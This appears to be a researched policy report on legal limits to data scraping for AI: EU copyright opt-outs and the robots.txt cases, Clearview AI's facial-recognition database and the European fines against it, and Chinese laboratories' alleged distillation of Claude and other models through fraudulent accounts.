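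Kneschke lost in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The regional court had leaned towards accepting the agency's ban as a valid opt-out, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*, but the appeal court did not. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the appeal court required a reservation to be "machine-actionable" as well as machine-readable, which means roughly that a crawler can obey it automatically.

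The ruling may be narrower than that summary suggests. Kneschke failed because he had not shown that software could read an ordinary sentence as a reservation in 2021. An owner who relied on the same sentence today might be able to show this, since language models now read terms of service easily. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) called the decision the first substantive judicial treatment of machine-readable reservations for AI, but its title described them as "still not actionable". According to heise online's *AI Training*, the owner has to supply the reservation in the right form, and the user has to prove compliance.

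The appeal court also accepted LAION's second defence, the research exception, which applies even when rights holders have validly reserved their rights. Companies can train commercial models with the dataset, but they have no decisive influence over LAION, so it still counted as a research organisation.

That exception does not automatically cover a commercial developer who uses the dataset. Because the dataset contains links and not images, the developer has to download each image itself, and would normally need to rely on Article 4 to make that copy. It would then have to respect any valid reservation in force on the day of the download. The appeal court did not need to decide whether training a model is also mining, because checking images against their descriptions already counted as mining.

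The Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing for 3 September 2026. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the German news site Zeitgeistish, gives 17 December as the decision date. A referral would probably leave the meaning of "machine-readable" open for another year or two.

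### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Most owners who reserve their rights in machine-readable form use robots.txt, a site's file of instructions to bots. Two lines are enough to tell GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training data, to stay out. But the file cannot block a crawler, and its technical standard states that it does not control access.

An opt-out addressed to all bots also turns away search engines. An owner can instead name only AI bots, but new ones appear all the time. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), an Amsterdam court found that Dutch news publishers that had listed a few AI companies' bots had not reserved their rights against a media-monitoring company that was not on the list.

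Many owners have objected only in ordinary language, such as terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose text is in common training datasets. In one of them, C4, robots.txt fully restricted crawling for about 5% of the text, while terms of service restricted it for about 45%. The two figures measure slightly different things. Still, if courts elsewhere follow Hamburg, a large share of the owners who objected may not have validly opted out.

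Measured compliance with robots.txt depends on which bots a study covers. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied their own university's web logs for 40 days while they changed the sites' robots.txt files. Among 130 bots that identified themselves, compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

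TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, checks the requests its clients' sites receive against those sites' robots.txt files. It reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored the files in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit gains if publishers worry about scraping, and its figure combines training crawlers with bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. Some companies think robots.txt shouldn't apply to the second kind. Perplexity, for example, says in its documentation that its user-triggered bot generally ignores the file.

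The network company Cloudflare ran a neater test in 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt, and then asked Perplexity's search engine about the sites' contents. Perplexity gave detailed answers, and Cloudflare traced visits to a crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Perplexity disputed the findings and accused Cloudflare, which sells bot-blocking tools, of attributing another company's traffic to Perplexity.

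These figures are more than a year old, and none of them separately measures how often the largest developers' training crawlers ignore a reservation. But they show that an owner cannot assume every bot will obey one.

### One publisher's reservation

Suppose a small French publisher owns the copyright in 4,000 home-repair guides, which anyone can read for free. On 1 March 2026 it disallows every AI crawler it knows of in its robots.txt file, and all of them comply. How much has it achieved?

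A developer had already crawled the site in January. The publisher had not yet reserved its rights, so Article 4 covered the copying, and it lets the developer keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The directive does not settle whether the developer may use them again for a new model in 2027. Training usually involves making further copies, and the publisher could argue that its reservation applies to those. The developer would answer that it is still doing the mining for which it made the first copy.

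In April another crawler finds one of the guides on a hobby forum, where a reader pasted it years ago. The forum's robots.txt file allows all bots, so the crawler copies the guide without violating it. The publisher can reasonably argue that it reserved its rights in the guide itself rather than in a web address, and that an unauthorised copy is not "lawfully accessible". But the crawler cannot detect the opt-out unless it can identify the guide. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by the organisation behind the best-known free licences, proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. If the registry identified works as well as websites, a developer could check a text against it wherever the crawler had found it.

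By then the first developer is also selling a model trained on the January crawl. The reservation does not affect that model. The publisher may have another claim, though, if the model can reproduce the text of the guides.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought such a claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The judgment, LG München I (2025), deals separately with the lyrics inside models 4 and 4o and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

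The Munich court distinguished between preparing the training data, training the model and using the finished model, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It reasoned that the exception does not cover lyrics that stay in the model, because they no longer serve the purpose of data mining. On that view, owners do not need to reserve their rights in works that a model has memorised.

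The Munich judgment was not final when issued. A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided, in a case about an image generator, that a model which stores no copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. The French publisher would have trouble using the Munich reasoning anyway, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, as famous lyrics do. A guide to bleeding a radiator, copied from one site, will more often leave no text in the model that the publisher can identify as its own.

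### Chatbots, search and the French decision

A chatbot can also fetch the publisher's pages when somebody asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, concerns this technique.

Like Company runs a free, advertising-funded Hungarian news site. In 2023 it reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Google's Gemini chatbot later summarised the article for a user and described a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the plan. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that neither detail was in the article. Like Company relies on a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, rather than on copyright.

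Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such advice but do not have to. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar discusses them anyway, and warns that some of his views are provisional. He concludes that training involves copying but that the mining exception generally covers it. If the court agrees, an owner who wants to prevent training on works in the EU will generally have to reserve its rights.

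Szpunar would let publishers object to a chatbot's answer if the chatbot got round a paywall or another measure against scraping, or if the answer follows the article's form of expression so closely that a reader doesn't need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts, and the dolphin summary probably fails the test.

Google argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to their use. Szpunar rejected this, partly because the same Google bots collect pages for both search and the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find. But he thought his approach would leave publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that these two points conflict, since a publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while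 Google can base its answers on another publisher's articles. The objection is persuasive for Google, but less so for a developer without a search engine, because a site can block that developer's crawler and lose few readers.

The French competition authority had already dealt with this link between search and AI in its Decision 24-D-03 of March 2024. It fined Google €250 million for breaking its 2022 commitments on how to negotiate with the press over payment for displaying news. Part of the decision concerned Bard, now Gemini. Google had trained Bard's underlying model on publishers' articles without telling them or the authority. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by blocking all indexing by Google, which also removed them from Google's search results and news services.

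On that day Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that publishers can list in robots.txt to refuse AI training without leaving search. It came about two months after Bard's launch in France and applied only to future use. A publisher that added it in October 2023 could not withdraw articles that Google had already used for training, and the authority did not require Google to retrain the model. The authority also did not decide whether the press publishers' right covered the training.

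The 2022 commitments worked somewhat like a contract, because Google had offered them itself. But the authority could fine Google for breaking them without proving what any publisher had lost. Google also could not cancel them by offering a few large publishers a better deal. In December 2025 the European Commission opened its own competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

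### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes developers answerable to a regulator for respecting reservations. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The Act's preamble extends the copyright policy requirement to models trained abroad. This matters because copyright law normally covers only copying within its own territory, and many large developers train their models in the United States.

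A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail to the copyright policy. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to have their crawlers follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, and to accept complaints from copyright owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and xAI have the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in some other way that they comply with the copyright rules. The code also encourages companies with a search engine not to let a site's opt-out from training harm its place in search results, which is the problem the French authority had found. This commitment is weakly worded, given that publishers' income depends on it.

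The training summary is of limited use to owners. The Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. The French publisher, with its 4,000 guides, could easily fall outside that list. If it did appear, it would learn that a developer had used its site, but not which guides were used or whether the crawler visited before or after 1 March.

Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that owners cannot inspect training data themselves, so this summary is their only routine source of information. He examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the US, and found none that gives authors a general right to acknowledgement when developers train on their work.

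The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced a fine under either copyright duty by early December. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even with stricter enforcement, the French publisher would have to bring its own lawsuit over a crawler that ignored its file, because the Office should not check training data work by work, according to the Act's preamble.

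### Developers' objections

AI developers complain that opt-outs are expensive to follow and hard to interpret. A rights holder might put a reservation in robots.txt, in a picture's metadata or in the site's terms, in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and these reservations can contradict one another. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, Wham (2026) warned that the European Commission could make AI development much harder and costlier by mandating ineffective opt-out tools. Wham wants it to support international standards instead.

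Creative Commons, which has different interests from the large developers, agrees with much of this. It told the Commission in October 2026 that opt-outs have no agreed standard and that the copyright status of works is hard to determine. But it complained that developers do not respect existing tools, including robots.txt.

Interpreting reservations is probably a bigger problem for developers than the cost of reading them. Having a language model read the terms of 20 million sites at a tenth of a cent each would cost $20,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. But a ban on "commercial use", for example, may or may not cover a company that gives its model away. A developer that guesses wrong may infringe copyright, while one that skips every doubtful site loses pages whose owners would not have minded. A common standard would help developers and site owners,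 although it would not stop crawlers that ignore it.

Some of the industry's allies doubt that owners should be able to opt out at all. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, prefers the EU's opt-out to requiring a licence for every work, but argues that unrestricted mining would bring larger economic gains. He adds that creators would keep some protection because copyright still applies to what a model produces. That protects a songwriter whose lyrics a model reproduces word for word, but it does much less for the publisher of the repair guides, whose readers can get the same advice from a chatbot in different words.

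## Clearview AI and the scraping of faces

Copyright seldom helps the person shown in a photograph, because it normally belongs to whoever took the picture. Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017 by Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, copied billions of photographs from public websites and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from, which may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. When *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, its database held about three billion images, and its customers included police forces and retailers.

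### How a photograph becomes searchable

Clearview's general counsel explained the system to a UK tribunal, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces the findings:

1. Crawlers copy photographs from websites, along with the page address, any caption and the name on the social media profile.
2. Software discards pictures that contain no face.
3. A machine-learning algorithm turns each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as a template of the face.
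4. The database stores similar vectors close together, which makes searching faster.
5. When a customer uploads a picture, the system makes a vector from it and returns up to 120 of the closest matches. The customer decides whether they show the same person.

Suppose a template had only three numbers. A stored photograph has the template (0.20, 0.70, 0.10), and a still from a security camera produces (0.25, 0.65, 0.10). The distance between them is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A stranger's template of (0.90, 0.10, 0.40) would be about 0.90 away from the still, so the system would return the stored photograph and not the stranger's. Real templates are much longer, but the system compares them in the same way.

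By October 2022 Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The company's own general crawler obeyed robots.txt, but Clearview also bought images from contractors whose scrapers ignored it. None of the scrapers could reach password-protected pages.

### The platforms' letters of 2020

Twitter wrote to Clearview in January 2020, demanding that it stop copying photographs and delete those it had. Google (on behalf of YouTube), Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo made similar demands within weeks, citing their terms of service. Ton-That replied in a television interview that Clearview had a constitutional right to public information, and compared the company to Google's search engine. YouTube answered that websites generally want to appear in search results and can opt out, while Clearview had secretly collected pictures of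 people without their consent.

None of the five appears to have sued. A contract claim would have faced the problem that later defeated Meta in *Bright Data*, because Clearview copied pages that anyone could open without logging in. In January 2023, Meta did sue Voyager Labs, another company that sold surveillance tools to police, accusing it of scraping through tens of thousands of fake accounts. Those accounts gave Meta an agreement to enforce.

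Apple also had an agreement with Clearview and had more leverage. In February 2020 it disabled Clearview's iPhone app because the company had distributed it to customers through a programme meant for a business's own staff. The ban took effect immediately but did not affect Clearview's database.

Even a successful lawsuit by a platform would have protected the people in the photographs only incidentally. A woman with no social media accounts might appear in a wedding picture that her cousin posts publicly. The cousin has accepted the platform's terms, but the woman has not, and neither of them has dealt with Clearview. Only the platform could enforce its ban on scraping, and, like the repair forum's owner, it might prefer to sell access. Its interests also differ from the woman's, since it loses control of its data while she loses the ability to walk past a camera without a stranger finding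 out who she is.

Platforms have sometimes been accused of misusing facial data themselves. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that its photo-tagging feature had made templates of Illinois users' faces without proper consent.

### The Illinois biometric privacy law

The Illinois law behind that settlement, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, forbids private companies to collect someone's biometric data without written consent, or to sell or otherwise profit from it. *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, explains that people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or for their actual loss if that is higher. If the woman in the wedding picture lived in Illinois, she could sue under this law without a contract or a copyright.

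The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law in an Illinois state court in May 2020. Clearview argued that the photographs were already public and that analysing them was protected speech, much like running a search engine. The argument has some force, because journalists and researchers also draw conclusions from public pictures. The ACLU replied that the law restricts making a template of someone's face, which is different from looking at a photograph or republishing it.

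In August 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that free speech protections applied to some extent, but found the consent requirement a justified limit. The case settled before any appeal court considered the free speech question. Clearview later had more success in Canada. In 2025 an Alberta court ruled that the province's consent rule for public online material restricted expression too broadly, partly because it would also apply to ordinary search engines.

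The ACLU settlement of May 2022 permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law. It also barred sales to Illinois state and local police for five years and required Clearview to offer Illinois residents an opt-out. Clearview had already said in May 2020 that it would drop its private customers, so the settlement's main effect was to make that decision enforceable in court. The settlement left Clearview free to sell to federal agencies and to police in other states, which are its main market.

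The protection for Illinois residents also had a technical weakness. Clearview blocked photographs whose embedded location data showed they were taken in Illinois, and stopped making templates from sites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. But by its own estimate, only about 2% of its images carried location data, because websites usually remove it when someone uploads a photograph. A portrait taken in Chicago and posted on a national social network would usually have escaped these filters. The opt-out covers such photographs only if the person knows about Clearview and requests it.

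### A settlement in shares

People from across the United States also sued Clearview for money, and a federal court in Chicago combined their cases. If the database contained ten million Illinois residents, damages of $1,000 each would total $10 billion, about 44 times the company's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. Illinois amended its law in 2024 to allow each person only one recovery for repeated collection of the same data, and a federal appeals court applied that limit to pending cases in April 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Seventh Circuit confirms retroactive application of BIPA's 2024 amendment*. The limit would not reduce the $10 billion figure, which assumes one payment per person.

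The retired judge who mediated the talks attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. Members of the class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold, or if a court-appointed official sold the stake or demanded 17% of the company's revenue instead. The lawyers would take 39.1% of the settlement, or about $20 million at that valuation. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

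The district court approved the deal in March 2025. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that brought the appeal for two objectors, argued that the deal made class members endorse the activity they had sued over and might leave them with nothing.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, cancelled the approval of the settlement (*In re: Clearview AI*, 2026). The court objected to how the shares were divided. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one share. The court did not object in principle to paying people in equity, or to the lack of a ban on scraping, since the likely alternative was bankruptcy. The case went back to the district court, and the class has so far received nothing.

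A separate California suit, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, was scheduled for a jury trial on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's 2025 article *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

The Illinois law was more effective at producing court orders than compensation. A company with little money can still obey an order to stop selling to shops, and an American court can punish it if it does not. The Seventh Circuit noted that when new biometric privacy laws in other states required it, Clearview had also extended its opt-out to those states, including California and Virginia, or stopped doing business there.

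### Fines in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives special protection to templates used to identify people. It applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, and covers any handling of data "related to" that monitoring. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Regulators in five countries fined Clearview for collecting faces without a valid legal basis, among other violations, and ordered it to stop and to delete the data.

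| Authority | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The Dutch authority threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if Clearview continued. Excluding those, the EU penalties come to €95.7 million, and the authorities appear to have collected none of it. Privacy International, a charity that helped start several of the investigations, said in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that the company had "rejected, ignored or evaded" its fines.

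Clearview says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It has argued this most fully in the UK, where it appealed against the fine. It had no office there, but UK organisations ran 721 searches during a free trial between June 2019 and March 2020.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the UK regulator's decisions, ruled for Clearview. It found that Clearview's customers monitored people's behaviour and that Clearview's work was related to that monitoring. But by then all the customers were foreign police and security bodies or their contractors, so the tribunal concluded that Clearview's work was outside the law's scope.

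The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exception the lower tribunal had used covers only activities that EU member states reserved for themselves, such as their own national security. A private company that sells a service to governments does not share their immunity. The judges also interpreted "monitoring" broadly to include automatically gathering and sorting data so that someone can profile a person later, even if nobody is watching at the time.

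Clearview's lawyer argued that regulating the company would mean regulating foreign states "by the back door", because it would change a tool their police rely on. The tribunal disagreed because those states could still do their work without Clearview. The lawyer also relied on an older principle that it is usually "futile in practice" for Parliament to legislate for foreigners outside the UK. The tribunal accepted the principle but said the GDPR expressly covers companies abroad. That is a good answer on whether the law applies, but it doesn't show how the UK could make Clearview pay.

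The decision did not make the fine payable either. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, and gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement by the ICO, the UK regulator.

The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three issues in the appeal: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work is related to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, which intervened in support of the regulator, argued that Clearview must lose the whole appeal if it loses on the first issue. If the regulator wins, the First-tier Tribunal still has to hear the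 dispute over the fine, more than four years after the regulator imposed it.

Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is plausible because a template does not record where someone lives, so Clearview would have trouble finding every UK resident in its database, just as it had trouble finding photographs from Illinois.

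### Collecting a fine from abroad

A regulator that fines a local company can ask a court to seize the company's bank account, but Clearview is based in New York and has no known assets in Europe. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and New York's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines. Clearview can therefore ignore European fines, even as they accumulate, as long as it stays out of Europe.

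Even if Clearview stays away from Europe, regulators there can act against police forces in their own countries that use it. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, in February 2021 for using the service unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect heavy fines for using it. These measures help close the European market to Clearview, but Europeans' faces remain in a database that police elsewhere can search.

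Regulators and campaigners have also pursued Clearview's executives. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Executives can be harder to shield than a company because, if convicted, they could be arrested when travelling to Europe. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and the United States might well refuse to extradite anyone over conduct that is largely legal there.

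Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban removes much of the argument over whether such a database could have a lawful basis. It also gives European authorities a clear case against a local start-up that copies Clearview's methods, though they would still have difficulty collecting fines from Clearview itself.

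## Copying AI models by mass querying

A company that wants to copy one of Anthropic's Claude models has to open an account or deal with somebody who has one. Anthropic therefore starts with a contract that forbids the copying, which the people in Clearview's database never had because Clearview took their faces from web pages that required no account. Even so, Anthropic has had great difficulty stopping rivals from training on Claude's answers.

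### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that answers the questions the "teacher" and the model that learns from its answers the "student". The student is usually smaller. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns from the grades. The most valuable answers include a reasoning trace, which is the working that a model writes out before its conclusion. A student that learns to reason better improves at many tasks, including some that the questions didn't cover.

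Large developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling somebody else's model can save a great deal of money. If the model's owner charges $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each cost $40,000, while the model itself may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Providers therefore forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic also argues on security grounds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons, and that distillation gives Chinese developers back some of the advantage that US chip controls are meant to deny them. Both arguments suit Anthropic's commercial interests, but they may still be right. Anthropic does not sell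 access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (each one request and its answer). Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's smaller number could matter, because its paper on the R1 model described fine-tuning on roughly 800,000 examples.

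Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

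By June a far larger campaign was under way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes it to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who wanted Claude's reasoning traces for the company's Qwen models. At its peak the campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second.

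The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
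| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | no period given | no total given | – |

The totals overstate how much training data the laboratories gained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have been used only to answer customers.

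Those customers also had contracts with the laboratories, and Anthropic thinks the forwarding probably broke the laboratories' terms as well as privacy laws. One forwarded session exposed working passwords for a Russian government database, typed in by someone who thought they were using DeepSeek.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic has published totals and descriptions but not its logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in July it cited distillation when it urged tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). OpenAI and Google have described similar activity against their own models, so the general pattern is more credible than any single number.

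### Henderson and Lemley's argument

Could Anthropic win a lawsuit over its terms? Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubted that such terms are enforceable. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Mark Lemley a law professor at Stanford. They wrote before the campaigns above, at a time when no model maker had gone to court over its terms and providers had done little more than suspend accounts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

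1. A licence has force only if the owner could otherwise keep others from using the thing. AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' outputs, which have no human author. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be purely functional and so unprotected as well.
2. Without copyright, the company has to rely on contract, and so runs into privity. If a customer posts the outputs online, a competitor can train on them without having promised anything.
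3. Even against a customer, copyright preemption may defeat the claim, as it may defeat Reddit's. The federal laws against hacking and against bypassing technical protections offer only limited help.
4. Terms that forbid competing models are weaker still, because antitrust law and other public policies disfavour private limits on competition.
5. Legislatures should therefore decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those by statute.

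Henderson and Lemley accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they think the alternative is worse. Companies would gain something like copyright in material that copyright law leaves free by design, and could use it against researchers and competitors.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, later agreed that weights and outputs are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but noted the lack of settled precedent.

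### Fraudulent accounts and foreign defendants

Henderson and Lemley's argument is most persuasive when a customer pays for an account in their own name and trains a small model on the answers. The companies in Anthropic's reports allegedly used false identities and stolen payment cards, which gives Anthropic a better case against them.

Someone who signs up under a false name has still accepted the terms. A laboratory that paid a reseller to open accounts for it would also have trouble denying that the reseller acted on its behalf. SenseTime is in a stronger position over some of its data. Anthropic found that it had bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. SenseTime had promised Anthropic nothing about those conversations, which is exactly the gap in Henderson and Lemley's second step. (It had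 also used Claude directly to write its training software, so it would not escape every claim.)

A customer's fraud also helps Anthropic with the third and fourth steps. Anthropic could base its case on the customer's lies about its identity and location rather than on copying. A rule against false identities also restricts competition much less than a rule against building a rival model. The federal anti-hacking statute fits the use of a stranger's stolen password much better than it fitted hiQ's reading of open LinkedIn pages. It is less clear that the statute covers an account Anthropic approved on the basis of a false application.

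Even a successful lawsuit could end in a judgment that is hard to enforce. Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, and a Chinese company without assets in the United States could ignore one, as Clearview ignores European fines. Alibaba has more to lose, because its shares trade in New York and it runs data centres in the United States.

It is also uncertain what Anthropic could recover. It might claim the price of the exchanges, but it would have refused to sell them to a Chinese laboratory at any price. A court could order a company to stop distributing the student model, but thousands of people may have copies if the company has published the weights. A trial would also let the defendants ask how Anthropic detects them. Anthropic did not list a lawsuit in its February or September account of its countermeasures.

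### The federal agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Its executive summary describes the conduct as unauthorised access that violates American companies' terms of use, but cites no statute that the conduct breaks.

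The advisory's evidence against DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
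| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Roughly |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold under those names. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out after R1, and three came out after the period when DeepSeek supposedly distilled them. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model when DeepSeek was building R1.

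DeepSeek kept updating both models, and released V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 that December. If "V3" covers those versions, most of the list becomes plausible, but the end date is still wrong. The errors may come from merging several reports. They don't show that DeepSeek is innocent, and GPT-4o could have contributed to the original models. But the list can't support the claim that R1 got its abilities from Claude, since every Claude model on it is newer than R1.

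The dates in the entries for other companies are only partly consistent. GPT-4o came out more than a year before Moonshot's Kimi K2, so that claim fits the timeline. MiniMax allegedly distilled Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but it released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Here too, the dates would fit if the claim refers to a later version of M2.

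Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose original versions OpenAI had withdrawn by early 2024. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone can download and run that model without an account, and Chae and colleagues concluded that the Apache licence does not allow limits on use. It is hard to see what Moonshot did wrong by training on that model's outputs.

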